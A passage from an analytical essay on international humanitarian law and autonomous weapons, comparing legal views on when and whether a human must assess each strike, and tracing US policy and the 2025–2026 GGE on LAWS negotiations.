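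Together, these measures have to give the user "reasonable certainty" about the weapon's effects. Experts at a workshop in Stockholm in June 2019 disagreed about whether better technology could one day make such limits unnecessary, but Boulanin and colleagues report that both sides accepted the three kinds of measure as a minimum.

France bans fully autonomous lethal weapons but permits "partially autonomous" ones, according to an AFP report that Gulf News carried in November 2026. Rear Admiral Vincent Sebastien, deputy director of the French defence ministry's AI agency, told AFP that a military commander always exercises "appropriate control", whose scope varies with the operational context and how critical the system is. That formula does not specify what the commander must have assessed, so it is compatible with both the ICRC's test of every possible strike and Roorda's test of expected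 effects.

### Whether the view permits too much

Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?* (2019), object that the wider loop leaves the weapon unrestrained once it is active. They concede that the concept may have limited relevance to deliberate targeting, but find it largely unhelpful in dynamic targeting, when the weapon looks for targets of opportunity. A state owes a duty of care to civilians throughout the attack, but under this approach its agents may lose the ability to influence events as soon as they activate the weapon. The danger is greatest with weapons that loiter, because the conditions that justified activation may change quickly, and an enemy will try to change them unexpectedly.

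They propose a default rule that a person chooses each target, either alone or from a program's suggestions. States could agree on exceptions. A person might only have to approve the strike if planners had already chosen the target. For defences against incoming fire, such as Phalanx or Israel's Iron Dome, a supervisor with a veto might be enough. A weapon's ability to loiter, learn or swarm would count in favour of more human control. They would never accept a weapon that selects and attacks targets with nobody involved after activation.

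This is a strong criticism of the wider loop, a concept the ICRC rejected in 2019 as an inadequate account of what the law requires. It is weaker against the rules the ICRC now proposes. If a Harpy were sent against military radars in an empty desert where the enemy jams every radio link, Amoroso and Tamburrini would forbid the attack because nobody could veto the strike. The ICRC's rules might allow it, provided that the area and time were limited and the munition destroyed itself if it found nothing. A supervisor would have little to notice there, and the ICRC's rules would already forbid the weapon in a town, where a supervisor might notice a great deal.

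However, those rules are not yet law. The ICRC reads existing law as allowing an officer to activate a weapon with some civilians nearby if she can judge every possible strike in advance. The objection is stronger here because even a careful forecast may fail within minutes. The duty to cancel or suspend an attack does not help much if the weapon gives her no way to do so. The ICRC's best answer is the duty to choose a different weapon whenever that is feasible and would spare civilians, but this does not help when she has no other suitable weapon.

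### Whether it asks more than the law asks of other weapons

Critics from the opposite side can argue that no attacker has ever known everything a weapon might hit. The Dutch councils argued this in 2015 against the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which wanted commanders to have full awareness of the target area and be able to react to any change. AIV replied that people have done without perfect, real-time awareness "since the invention of the catapult", and that only modern weapons let anyone redirect a projectile or abort an attack. Roorda likewise quotes NATO doctrine that the law does not judge targeting decisions by perfection or hindsight, though it does not excuse recklessness, negligence or wilful blindness.

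The same objection applies to the ICRC's phrase "any and all possible strikes". The proportionality rule concerns the harm that an attacker expects. A gunner knows that a shell occasionally falls short, and nobody concludes that all shelling near a village is unlawful because one shell might hit a house. Taken literally, the ICRC's phrase would forbid activating a weapon whenever there was any chance that it would mistake a tractor for a launcher.

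The ICRC probably does not mean this. Elsewhere, its position paper asks users to predict a weapon's effects "with a reasonable degree of certainty" and condemns activation where civilian vehicles "could reasonably be expected" to trigger strikes. But the central formula is not well drafted, because it applies the limit of reasonable foreseeability only to changes in circumstances, not to the machine's own mistakes. It is more sensible to read the formula as requiring the officer to ask of every foreseeable kind of strike what a reasonable commander would ask of a single strike.

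On that reading the double standard largely disappears. Someone who fires a guided missile chooses the target, the time and the place, so there is usually one intended strike to assess, while a battery commander who orders ten fire missions has ten to assess. The officer with the searching weapon must answer the same legal question about more possible strikes, and answer it earlier, because she has left the choice of target to the weapon. A commander who shells a wood without knowing which soldiers are in it is closer to her position, but unlike her, he still decides when and roughly where the strikes will land.

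This strict requirement limits the military usefulness of searching weapons. They are most useful when launchers are hidden across a large area, but that is also when the possible strikes are hardest to judge. Roorda cites the legal scholar Markus Wagner's concern that the state of the technology could make such weapons ineffective in the large majority of operations. Roorda answers that planning can reduce the uncertainty, though it can do so much more for a valley that a drone has watched all morning than for a province that nobody has observed.

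A weapon that can strike many times may also need stricter requirements, because the chance of at least one error grows with each strike. If it mistakes a civilian lorry for a launcher in one strike out of a hundred, and the errors are independent, a mission of five strikes has about a 5 per cent chance of at least one such error, and a mission of 200 strikes has about an 87 per cent chance. A commander might reasonably accept the risk of each of the 200 strikes and still be very likely to hit a civilian lorry during the mission. An officer who applies the ICRC's test strike by strike could miss this cumulative risk, but the cap on the number of engagements that the ICRC wants in a treaty would still limit it.

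## The view that the law fixes no stage for human judgement

The two views described so far tie the human assessment to a particular moment, either the choice of the target or the activation of the weapon. Some lawyers and the US government think that IHL ties it to neither. They read the rules on attack as defining a lawful attack and how much care the attacker must take, while leaving states to decide which people make the necessary judgements and when.

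The officer in the valley shows why this view is attractive. Suppose engineers tested her weapon until it hardly ever mistook a lorry for a launcher, military lawyers reviewed it, and her headquarters allowed its use only far from any building. She checks that the valley meets those conditions and activates the weapon for six hours. It finds a loaded launcher in an empty field and destroys it. She did not judge every possible strike, which the ICRC would require her to do, and nobody looked at that launcher. But the target was military, no civilian was in danger, and people took care at every stage. It is hard to name a rule that this attack broke, unless the law also prescribes who must make which judgement and when.

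### Making the judgement earlier

Schmitt and Thurnher, who both taught at the US Naval War College, made the best-known version of the argument in *Out of the Loop* (2013). They were responding to a Human Rights Watch report that called for a ban on autonomous weapons.

They concede to the critics that someone has to value the military advantage and decide which precautions are feasible and how much doubt about a target is too much. They did not expect machines to do any of this in the foreseeable future. But they argue that a weapon's inability to make these judgements does not make it unlawful, because people still make them in a different phase of the targeting process.

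People first exercise this judgement when they program the weapon. They decide, for instance, how much doubt should stop it from firing, and express that as a number software can check. A preset limit on civilian harm would work the same way. They do this during development if the weapon has fixed settings, but can do it just before launch or by radio during the mission if the settings are adjustable. The weapon compares its sensor data with the limits, and if an attack would exceed them, it breaks off or signals an operator for guidance. Schmitt and Thurnher liken the limits to rules of engagement, which armed forces often make stricter than the law.

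They call the commander's order to send the weapon into battle the "decisive juncture". The commander has to understand the weapon's range and blast radius, and also the values that somebody else built into it. A force can accept more doubt on a battlefield with heavy fighting than in a quiet district, so settings that are reasonable in one place may be unlawful in the other. If the commander cannot change settings that are unlawful for a place, he or she must not deploy the weapon there. A reviewer would ask whether the decision to use the weapon was reasonable, given how many features of its surroundings it could evaluate, how accurately, and how fast those surroundings were changing. As more time passes since a person last set the weapon, it becomes more likely to do something nobody anticipated, and using it generally becomes less reasonable.

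This is close to the view that a person must assess the attack at launch. But the ICRC expects the officer to satisfy herself about every possible strike, while Schmitt and Thurnher let her rely on judgements others have already built in and test her decision as a whole. Their reason for involving her also differs from the ICRC's. They expect people to keep making these judgements because machines are not good enough at them, but they allow for an exception if AI improves dramatically.

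Supporters of this view also doubt that a person close to the strike always protects civilians. In 1988 the computers of the USS *Vincennes* correctly showed an Iranian airliner climbing, but the crew believed it was descending to attack and shot it down. In 1994 two American F-15s flew a close visual pass over two US Army helicopters in northern Iraq, mistook them for Iraqi helicopters and attacked. Both cases count against the assumption that a human observer is the best safeguard, but they do not show that a machine deciding alone would have held its fire. Measuring an airliner's altitude, as the ship's computers did, is much easier than working out whether an aircraft is hostile.

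### An analysis that a machine might perform

The American law professor Jensen (2020) goes further in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, arguing that IHL does not require any human judgement in selecting and engaging targets.

Jensen first points to disagreement among states. Greece and Germany have supported the view that the law requires some human control over selecting and engaging targets. The United Kingdom argued in 2019 that control comes from the cumulative effect of safeguards during a weapon's development and use, and that direct human involvement in every action may be neither practical nor desirable. In the same year Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, told a conference of the Israel Defense Forces that there is "nothing intrinsically valuable about manually operating a weapon system". In Ney's view, human control can help an armed force comply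 with the law but is not an end in itself. Jensen concludes that because states disagree this much, no one can claim that the law already prohibits weapons that select targets without human judgement.

He then reads the precautions in Article 57 as prescribing an analysis, and thinks nothing in the article stops a machine that can do the analysis adequately from doing it. He cites the Japanese lawyer Masahiro Kurosaki, who thinks the proportionality rule developed through the reasonable military commander standard without being intrinsically tied to commanders' judgement. Jensen's companion paper, *The (Erroneous) Requirement for Human Judgment (and Error)* (2020), concludes that the law should demand the "best application possible" of its rules, whoever or whatever achieves it.

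Jensen does not require a human to perform the proportionality analysis, but he does require that it be performed. A state may not field a weapon that selects and engages targets unless the proportionality rule is applied to its attacks, and the weapon must be able to cancel an attack on evidence from its own sensors or from outside. He accepts, for the sake of argument, that present technology is incapable of humanlike judgement. On that assumption, the officer could not leave the weighing to today's weapons, but her successor could if the machines became good enough.

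Jensen's argument from disagreement among states is a good answer to the claim that they have agreed on a human-judgement rule. But states can disagree about what a treaty requires without agreeing that it requires nothing. The meaning of Article 57 still has to be worked out from its text, so Jensen's view depends on his reading of the article, which the disagreement does not support.

His standard also leads to a comparison between machines and people. Heller (2023), in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, similarly challenges objections based on the weapons not being human, including the claim that they can never comply with IHL because they lack understanding and compassion. Bo (2025), an international criminal lawyer, rejects setting humans against autonomous weapons, or human error against machine error. There is some reason to distrust such comparisons,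 because a person chooses the weapon, its settings and where to use it, and a lorry may be wrongly struck because of all three choices. A low error rate in tests is weak evidence of how well a hurried officer will make those choices.

### Duties that bind people and not weapons

Wood (2026), who studies the ethics of military technology, reaches a permissive conclusion from nearly the opposite premise in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*. Wood argues that a machine can neither comply with the law nor break it. The rule of distinction binds the person who fires a rifle, so nobody expects the rifle itself to distinguish soldiers from civilians. Attacks are acts of violence, and only agents can act. On this view, an autonomous weapon executes a process that someone set in motion, as a shell follows the path that its gun gave it.

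Wood therefore concludes that no weapon is unlawful just because it sometimes fails to tell civilians from fighters. The users of such a weapon need to know what it does reliably, where it fails and which civilians it might strike by mistake, and then decide whether it is predictable enough for a particular mission. He thinks this is often fairly easy for weapons aimed at tanks, missiles or warships. Where fighters wear no uniform, both people and machines may have to hold their fire until someone takes part in the violence.

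Wood tests the argument on an enemy command centre in a city. Between five and ten civilians usually work in the building, and a few dozen more work in an office next door. He stipulates that the target is important enough to justify up to twenty civilian deaths. A guided bomb would kill everyone inside and pose a small risk to the office. The attacker also has a small armed drone that recognises uniforms very reliably and weapons less reliably. It would kill every soldier, but also three to five civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol.

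Wood concludes that if the bomb would be lawful, the drone must be too, and that using the bomb would be illegal because the drone achieves the same result with fewer deaths. Schmitt and Thurnher had already argued more generally that a ban on autonomous weapons could force an army to use a worse weapon. They added that, conversely, an army must not use an autonomous weapon if another available system would achieve the same result with less harm to civilians.

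One objection is that the bomb kills the cleaner incidentally, whereas the drone selects the cleaner and shoots. Wood replies that the attacker aims both weapons at the command centre, and that the drone has no intentions of its own. That reply works if the whole mission is one attack on one building. If each shot is a separate attack, the attacker has launched some attacks on people whom nobody verified as fighters, knowing that the drone would make such mistakes. The comparison of deaths remains a powerful moral argument, but it does not establish whether the law counts the mission as one attack or many.

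On Wood's view, the officer in the valley carried out the attack when she deployed the weapon, so a person always makes the relevant judgement. Jensen could accept an attack in which a machine had done the whole legal analysis, provided the analysis was good enough. Schmitt and Thurnher agree with Wood about present weapons but are more permissive about future ones.

### What American policy requires

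The best-known policy that avoids fixing a stage is the United States' Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's rules on autonomy in weapons. It dates from November 2012 and was last updated in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

The word "appropriate" sets no fixed level. The phrase covers decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and the reviews extend to the training, doctrine and controls that people need to make those decisions well. It cannot mean that a person must approve each strike. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* explains that the directive covers weapons that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A duty to approve every strike would ban these weapons, but the directive regulates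 their approval.

The 2012 version, which Schmitt and Thurnher describe in detail, exempted some weapons from special approval. These included supervised systems that defend bases and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, so long as they did not select people as targets. Weapons outside the listed categories needed the consent of two under secretaries of defence and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before formal development and again before fielding.

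| Subject | Before development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The design lets commanders and operators exercise it | Controls, doctrine and training have demonstrably made it possible |
| Operation | The weapon finishes in the time its users intend, or else stops or asks for input | Operators can understand its status and switch functions on and off |
| Failures | The design limits unintended engagements and loss of control | Sufficient safeguards are in place |
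| Testing | Plans for realistic tests that include enemy action | Results on performance and reliability in such conditions |
| Law | A preliminary legal review | A completed legal review |

DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the 2023 version still assigns senior officials to oversee development, testing, fielding and use, with some exceptions. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) reports that people who authorise, direct or operate the weapons must also use appropriate care and follow the law of war. The policy therefore calls for some judgement during use as well as development, but does not specify how much of that judgement must concern any particular target.

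On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) objected to a rapid rewrite. He credited the existing rules with ensuring that weapons work as intended, stay within a geographical area and allow users to terminate an engagement, and asked how the Pentagon would protect testing and commanders' judgement. But Michael Horowitz, who helped write the Biden administration's policies, told Breaking Defense that he saw more continuity than change in the memorandum. The deadline passed in early September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a replacement.

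The Pentagon's other documents are moving towards less human involvement. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes a targeting doctrine approved in April 2026 that envisages systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them. The doctrine adds that the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems. But a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That assurance is stronger than the directive's, but it concerns the department's stated practice, not its view of what the law requires.

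Israel's practice also counts against a duty to assess each target. Its industry makes the Harpy NG, a version of the radar-hunting munition that can fly for up to nine hours over an area that people have chosen. But this practice does not show which legal theory Israel relies on. It fits the launch view about as well as the view that no stage is fixed, since the people who send a Harpy can choose an area where every enemy radar would be a lawful target.

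### A duty that nobody performs

If many people share the duty to judge an attack, each may assume that someone else has done it. Suppose the weapon in the valley strikes a launcher beside a school. The engineers had tested whether the weapon could recognise launchers, but left its users to consider the surroundings. The lawyers had reviewed the weapon but not this mission. Headquarters had set the weapon's limits for open country and expected the officer to notice anything unusual. The officer knew the weapon had passed every review and assumed that its software dealt with schools. Each did part of the job, but nobody considered whether destroying one launcher was worth the children's lives.

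The legal review would not have caught this. Schmitt and Thurnher explain that the review covers whether a weapon is lawful in its intended use, and generally leaves out proportionality and precautions because they depend on the circumstances of an attack. On their own account of the law, it is therefore very difficult for design and testing alone to be enough, because someone has to relate the weapon's capabilities to the place where it will be used.

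Some evidence also suggests that the early stages are weaker in practice than on paper. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, published a survey of officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. WSKG's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of the ten said their project's requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The office that helps teach those principles had filled three of its ten posts.

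The survey's sample is small and includes surveillance and planning tools as well as weapons. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and the principles are guidance, separate from the reviews under Directive 3000.09. The survey does not show that anyone skipped those reviews, but it suggests that an officer should hesitate to assume that earlier stages have dealt with everything she cannot check. DefenseScoop notes that the Pentagon says little about how it applies the directive to specific weapons, which is a further reason for caution.

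Software that directs many weapons at once makes the problem worse. CSIS points out that people still tend to apply the directive's definition to the drone or munition, although the software that assigns its targets may be what selects them. If reviewers examine each drone but not the software, nobody reviews the most important choice, which is the selection of targets.

Defenders of the view answer that armies have always divided such work and have a chain of command to coordinate it. Jensen borrows an example from the Dutch scholar Merel Ekelhof, in which a pilot flies to a target that a team including a lawyer has already checked. Cloud hides the ground, so the pilot relies on the briefing, the aircraft's computer and the bomb's guidance, without gathering intelligence or doing legal analysis. Nobody considers such an attack unlawful merely because the pilot did not assess the target.

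Schmitt and Thurnher argue that an operator commits a war crime by sending a weapon that cannot tell civilians from fighters into an area where the two mix, and that a superior who orders this or knowingly fails to stop it is also guilty. They would not normally hold a system's designers criminally responsible unless the designers built it to commit crimes. *Command Responsibility* (2021) proposes the law on superiors' liability as a model for defining meaningful human control. Jensen adds that the armed forces can use internal inquiries, sanctions and reforms to address failures that criminal law misses because nobody intended harm.

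Jensen reads the treaty's phrase "those who plan or decide upon an attack" broadly enough to include people in research, production and approval, and concludes that no accountability gap remains. The drafting history he cites supports only the part of this reading that spreads the duty across ranks, since Switzerland and several other delegations worried that the phrase would burden junior officers with decisions that belonged to their superiors. An engineer who tests a sensor years before a war is a much less natural example of someone who plans an attack than an officer is.

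The chain of command is a good answer to the complaint that nobody can be blamed, but a weaker answer to the complaint that nobody made the assessment, because a general can be held responsible for an attack that no one assessed beforehand. Ekelhof's example of the pilot does not answer the second complaint either. The pilot could trust the briefing because other people had assessed that target, while in the valley nobody had assessed a launcher beside a school.

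Defenders of the view can close this gap by giving one person the task of checking that the separate judgements together cover the attack. Schmitt and Thurnher already assign this task to the commander who orders the weapon into battle. She may rely on the engineers for the weapon's error rate and on headquarters for the value of the launchers, but she has to notice that none of them considered the school. The view then differs from the launch view mainly in how much of other people's work she may accept without checking. Jensen could avoid giving anyone this task only if a machine did the weighing itself, and he does not claim that such a machine exists.

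## Whether the treaties require a human assessment or only a lawful result

Whether a machine could lawfully weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage depends on what Additional Protocol I requires. If the treaty requires only a lawful result, an army may leave the assessment to any person or program that gets it right. If it requires a person to make the assessment, a program cannot replace that person, however accurate it becomes. The wording gives some support to both readings, because some of the rules on attack specify who must act and others do not.

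| Provision | Who must act | What the rule requires |
|---|---|---|
| Article 57(1) | Nobody named | Constant care to spare civilians during military operations |
| Article 57(2)(a) | "Those who plan or decide upon an attack" | Verify targets, choose less harmful means, refrain from deciding to launch a disproportionate attack |
| Article 57(2)(b) | Nobody named | Cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military or the harm would be excessive |
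| Article 51(5)(b) | Nobody named | No attack that "may be expected" to cause excessive civilian harm |

The proportionality rule appears in two articles. Article 51 prohibits disproportionate attacks without specifying whose expectation counts. Article 57 applies the same test to the people who plan or decide on an attack, and requires them not to launch one that fails it.

### A duty to judge

Article 57(2)(a) gives duties to the people who plan or decide on an attack, and those duties involve thinking. An officer who must refrain from launching an attack that would kill too many civilians has to form some view of how many it would kill and whether that is too many. On this reading, "may be expected" refers to the officer's own expectation, which a reviewer then compares with a reasonable commander's.

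In *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, Bruun, Bo and Goussac (2023) examined how the law governs the development and use of autonomous weapons. The legal experts they consulted often argued that some rules expressly address humans, so armed forces cannot delegate all their legal duties to machines. Article 57(2)(a) was their most frequent example. The United Kingdom also reads the article as requiring judgements. According to a United Nations transcript, its delegate told the GGE on 1 September 2026 that these judgements concern the expected effects and the anticipated military advantage, and that armed forces implement them through measures of control. But it thinks people can make such judgements well before a strike. A state can therefore accept that the treaty requires human judgement and still deny that a person must assess each target.

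The duty to verify makes it hard to argue that only the result counts. Suppose the officer activates her weapon over the valley without looking at a map, a drone picture or the weapon's manual. By luck, it finds one launcher in an empty field and destroys it. The target was military and no civilian was hurt, but she broke Article 57 because she did not do everything feasible to verify the target. An attack can also be lawful despite a bad result, as with the families who returned unseen through a cellar. According to Bruun and colleagues, states and experts seem to agree that an incident is not a violation if nobody intended or foresaw it and the attacker had taken enough care, but they have not settled how much care is enough.

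Even the United States, which rejects any fixed level of human involvement, wrote in comments to the GGE in 2020 that commanders and other decision-makers "must make a good faith assessment" of the information available to them (quoted in Bruun and colleagues).

### A rule on who answers

Someone who holds the rival reading can accept all of this except that the officer has to do the work herself. On that reading, "those who plan or decide" are the people responsible if the precautions fall short. Much of the law works this way. A taxpayer must file a correct return and pays the penalty for a false one, but may leave every calculation to an accountant or a program. Commanders already rely on analysts to estimate civilian casualties and on computers to model blasts.

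The provisions that don't specify who must act best fit the reading that the treaties require only a lawful result. Article 57(2)(b) requires that an unlawful attack be cancelled or suspended, no matter who or what does it. Finland's delegate told the GGE that every weapon reaches a point after which people can no longer abort the attack, but that an autonomous weapon's own software could still do so. If the weapon over the valley breaks off its attack after detecting a school bus, it has suspended the attack as the rule requires, even though no person saw the bus.

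The missing subject is weak evidence, however, because drafters may leave out a subject when too many people would fit. The ICRC's 1987 commentary applies the duty to cancel mainly to those who carry out the attack, but also to those who planned it. On that account, the drafters left out the subject so that the duty would cover pilots and gunners, and the omission has nothing to do with machines. The comparison with tax is also imperfect, because an inspector can recalculate a tax bill and find the correct figure, but no calculation can establish how many deaths destroying a launcher would justify.

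The drafting history concerns the worry that these duties would burden junior officers, not whether a human must make the assessment. Switzerland ratified the Protocol in 1982 with a reservation that Article 57(2) created obligations only for commanders at battalion level or above. It withdrew the reservation in 2005.

The Swiss reservation gives some support to both readings. Switzerland treated the provision as imposing duties on particular officers, which suggests that it is more than a rule for blaming the state. But a government that wanted to protect its lieutenants from blame would draft much the same reservation. While the reservation was in force, Switzerland also accepted that a junior officer could carry out an attack without personally owing any of these duties, which belonged to a superior. This is weak evidence against the view that whoever is closest to the target must assess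 it. Nobody in this debate was choosing between a person and a program, so the history cannot settle whether a program may do the assessment.

### What the wording means for the three views

Much of the argument that a person must assess each target depends on the word "specific" in Article 51, which prohibits attacks that are not directed at a specific military objective. Bruun and colleagues found that some lawyers accept a class of targets, such as enemy launchers, as specific enough, while others insist on one particular target when the weapon is autonomous. Even if the stricter lawyers are right, Article 51 requires only that the attack be directed at that target, not that a person pick it out.

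The view that a person must assess the attack at launch has a firmer basis in the text, because Article 57 refers to a decision to launch. Those who make that decision must refrain from attacking if they should expect excessive harm, so when they decide, they must already have grounds for thinking the harm will not be excessive. The article does not specify how many of those grounds may come from other people or machines.

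The lawyers who think that the law fixes no stage for the assessment can point to the word "plan", since the article sets no earliest date for planning. Work done months before a mission can count towards the precautions. But that work has to be relevant to the attack that somebody eventually decides to launch. The engineers' tests of the weapon fell short because they never considered the school.

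The treaty requires people to take care and to decide, as well as requiring a lawful result. It leaves much open about how they inform themselves.

### Agreement on human agency

Bruun and colleagues drew on proposals to the GGE and on a November 2022 workshop in Stockholm with 27 legal experts from governments, international organisations and universities. They found general agreement that IHL doesn't prevent people from using autonomous functions to inform, support and carry out parts of the decisions that the law requires. They also found general agreement that this reliance has limits, but not on where those limits lie. As reasons for limits, the experts cited the wording of Article 57, the impossibility of holding a machine accountable, the need to judge some questions in context, and the Martens Clause.

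One of the rules the participants discussed was the duty to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. Most, and perhaps all, would have accepted a programmed threshold for doubt as an extra safeguard but not as a replacement for evaluation by a human.

They also thought that before users can judge an attack, they need to know such things as what kinds of target the weapon could strike, what will trigger it, how the surroundings could affect it, when a person can intervene, and how it might fail or misidentify a target. Several participants thought it unrealistic to require users to know the programming in depth. An officer activating the weapon could know most of what users need to know, but she could hardly know it about a particular launcher that the weapon has not yet found.

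The United States and the United Kingdom were among the states that would allow heavy reliance on machines, provided that decisions still reflect human agency and people remain accountable. Some participants in Stockholm suggested that the present limits on reliance are technical, not legal. If so, the limits would disappear as machines improve, without any change in the law. Bruun and colleagues ask states to make clear whether the limits they mean are technical or legal.

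Agreement that the law requires human agency does little to settle which of the three views is right, because all three can accept it. Bruun and colleagues assume that people must exercise agency to perform certain IHL obligations properly, and do not derive this from the treaty. By agency they mean, for example, reasoning deliberately and exercising one's will over targeting decisions. An officer can do that for one launcher or for a six-hour mission, and perhaps a committee can do it when approving a target profile.

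### From the 2019 conclusions to the July 2026 draft

The GGE works by consensus, and in 2019 no participating state blocked its conclusion that IHL "imposes obligations on States, parties to armed conflict and individuals, not machines". Under that conclusion, a weapon cannot owe the duty to verify a target, but it remains open whether a person who owes that duty may use a weapon to perform it.

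In 2023 the states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons gave the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) three years to formulate elements of an instrument, without deciding whether it would be binding. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised a draft after each round. The version of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), stated that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to keep the use and effects of these weapons within the law. To ensure this, it said, states should, among other measures, operate the weapons under a responsible chain of command, including "assessment of legal obligations by a human".

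This phrase was the closest the draft came to a rule on human assessment, but its wording was loose. It called for the person to assess legal obligations, particularly in view of the effects of identifying, selecting and engaging targets. Both a legal adviser who studied those effects before the mission and an operator who examined every target could claim to have done this. The draft said states "should" ensure the measure, although it used "must" elsewhere. It also stated at the top that nothing was agreed until everything was agreed.

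The group's draft report of 7 July 2026 kept the main idea in paragraph 36. Human Rights Watch summarised the paragraph as requiring a responsible chain of command, so that a human can assess compliance with legal obligations and ethical considerations. It also contained limits on the operation, a bar on systems changing their own mission parameters, and a way to deactivate the weapon. Norway's delegate noted that the draft made clear that human judgement and control did not necessarily mean constant direct control. By then the chair had dropped a measure from the December text that would have limited these weapons' targets to military objects. The ICRC asked for it to be restored as a more precise restriction to military objectives by nature.

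### "Provided they determine"

On 11 August the chair circulated further suggestions to help states find a compromise. He changed the main phrase from "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment". He also added that human beings exercise this control directly or indirectly, "provided they determine", on the basis of the attack's anticipated effects, that the use will comply with the law. This was more specific than the December wording because it stated what a person had to determine and on what basis.

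The United Nations transcript of 1 September shows that states were far apart on the draft sentence about human determination. Israel objected that IHL does not require a human determination, and feared that readers would take the sentence to require one for each use. It wanted the paragraph to state the legal outcome without addressing how decisions are made. Its own version kept direct or indirect human control but replaced the human determination with the condition that the use "will comply with applicable IHL". Israel also listed system design among the ways people may exercise judgement.

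Israel's statement is the clearest by any government in the debate that the law requires an outcome rather than a human finding. It has the same problem as the example of the officer who got lucky, because customary law, which binds Israel even though Additional Protocol I does not, also requires attackers to take precautions. Israel could fairly reply that its wording already covers precautions, since an attack without them does not comply with IHL. But the outcome then includes how people behaved, which again raises the question of what they must do themselves.

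Norway and Pakistan objected to the same words for the opposite reason. Norway read them as suggesting that a determination before activation is always enough. It argued that such a determination is sometimes enough, but that the duty of constant care in Article 57 also requires people to reassess when circumstances change. Pakistan feared that a state could satisfy the paragraph by making a determination in good faith, even if it had no means of restraining the weapon afterwards. Its delegate distinguished care, which is a standard of conduct, from capacity, which is an ability to act.

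Ireland proposed that people should remain able to act on their judgement throughout the operation of the system. Singapore considered this impossible in air defence, where a threat may arrive within seconds. Finland would have accepted the proposal if it had not applied throughout the operation. Norway, which had suggested a similar text, denied that the wording implied constant control. It said that if the law requires a judgement at some point, people must be able to apply the result to the weapon at that point.

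Israel opposed the phrase "human judgment and control" because, taken as a single concept, it might suggest that someone must control the weapon continuously. Pakistan replied that referring only to "control" might suggest that a machine could control itself.

Other states took positions in between. Denmark accepted that no explicit rule of IHL requires human judgement and control, but held that complying with the rules when using an autonomous weapon always takes some human involvement. Canada thought that people could take the necessary measures before or during an attack, and did not regard the listed measures as existing obligations. The ICRC said that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. Ukraine defended the reference to anticipated effects by citing the reasonable military commander standard,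 which it attributed to the Yugoslavia tribunal. That standard presupposes a forecast of what an attack will do, but does not settle who or what may make the forecast.

Denmark's position fits the treaty best. Article 57 contains no separate duty to exercise human judgement and control, but its duties are hard to perform without people who gather information and act on it.

### The report of September 2026

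On Thursday 3 September the chair issued a revised draft and explained it to the group. He had removed a paragraph under which states would refrain from making or transferring weapons that nobody could use lawfully. Some states had rejected the word "shall" in that paragraph because it sounded like a treaty, and he thought "should" might weaken existing obligations. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the removal. The United States wanted the text to state legal principles accurately and to make clear where it was stating something else.

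On Friday evening the chair stopped the clock, a diplomatic device that lets a meeting run past its deadline. The group adopted its report by consensus in the early hours of 5 September, though the official date is 4 September. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2026), lists the report as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

The report kept the reversed phrase, "control and human judgment", and the chair presented this as a requirement for ensuring compliance with international law applicable in armed conflict. The following week, he told a preparatory meeting that the report also specifies how people exercise this control and judgment and which measures help them do so, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He did not describe any duty to assess each target, and neither did Human Rights Watch in its account of the result.

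| Text | Wording on the human role | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| GGE conclusions, 2019 | Obligations fall on states, parties and individuals, "not machines" | Whether people may use machines to perform them |
| Rolling text, December 2025 | "Assessment of legal obligations by a human" | When, and whether for each target |
| Draft report, July 2026 | A chain of command in which a human can assess compliance | How closely the human follows the operation |
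| Chair's suggestion, August 2026 | Direct or indirect control, "provided they determine" that the use will comply | Whether a finding before activation is enough |
| Adopted report, September 2026 | "Control and human judgment" to ensure compliance | Whether existing law already requires it, and at what stage |

Human Rights Watch considers the final report significantly watered down. It says the report dropped references to design and development, the mention of ethical considerations, and the terms predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It also complains that the text now refers only to IHL instead of all international law. The chair's phrase, "international law applicable in armed conflict", is somewhat wider than IHL. Norway had said earlier in the week that similar wording from the United States would also cover human rights law to the extent that it applies in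 armed conflict.

Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on weakening the text, but does not attribute each deletion to a particular government. Austria complained that a few delegations, which it did not name, had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. The public debate only partly shows who objected to what. Israel found it confusing that one measure combined the assessment of legal and ethical considerations with a responsible chain of command and control. In a session on the technical terms, which the United Nations transcribed, the United Kingdom pointed out that "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" have no distinct legal meaning, but it was willing to keep explainability. Australia, France and Singapore wanted to soften the standard with a word such as "adequately", and Mexico, Peru and Ukraine defended some or all of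 the terms.

These cuts affect the three views differently. An officer who must judge an attack at launch needs a weapon whose behaviour she can predict. The adopted report no longer uses that word, but the chair said the report still requires people to be able to understand the weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. Removing the references to design is a bigger problem for the view that no stage is fixed for the legal judgement. If engineers may make part of that judgement, their work needs at least as much regulation as the officer's. The report does contain measures for various stages of a weapon's life, including the earlier ones.

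### Turkey, Russia and the weight of the text

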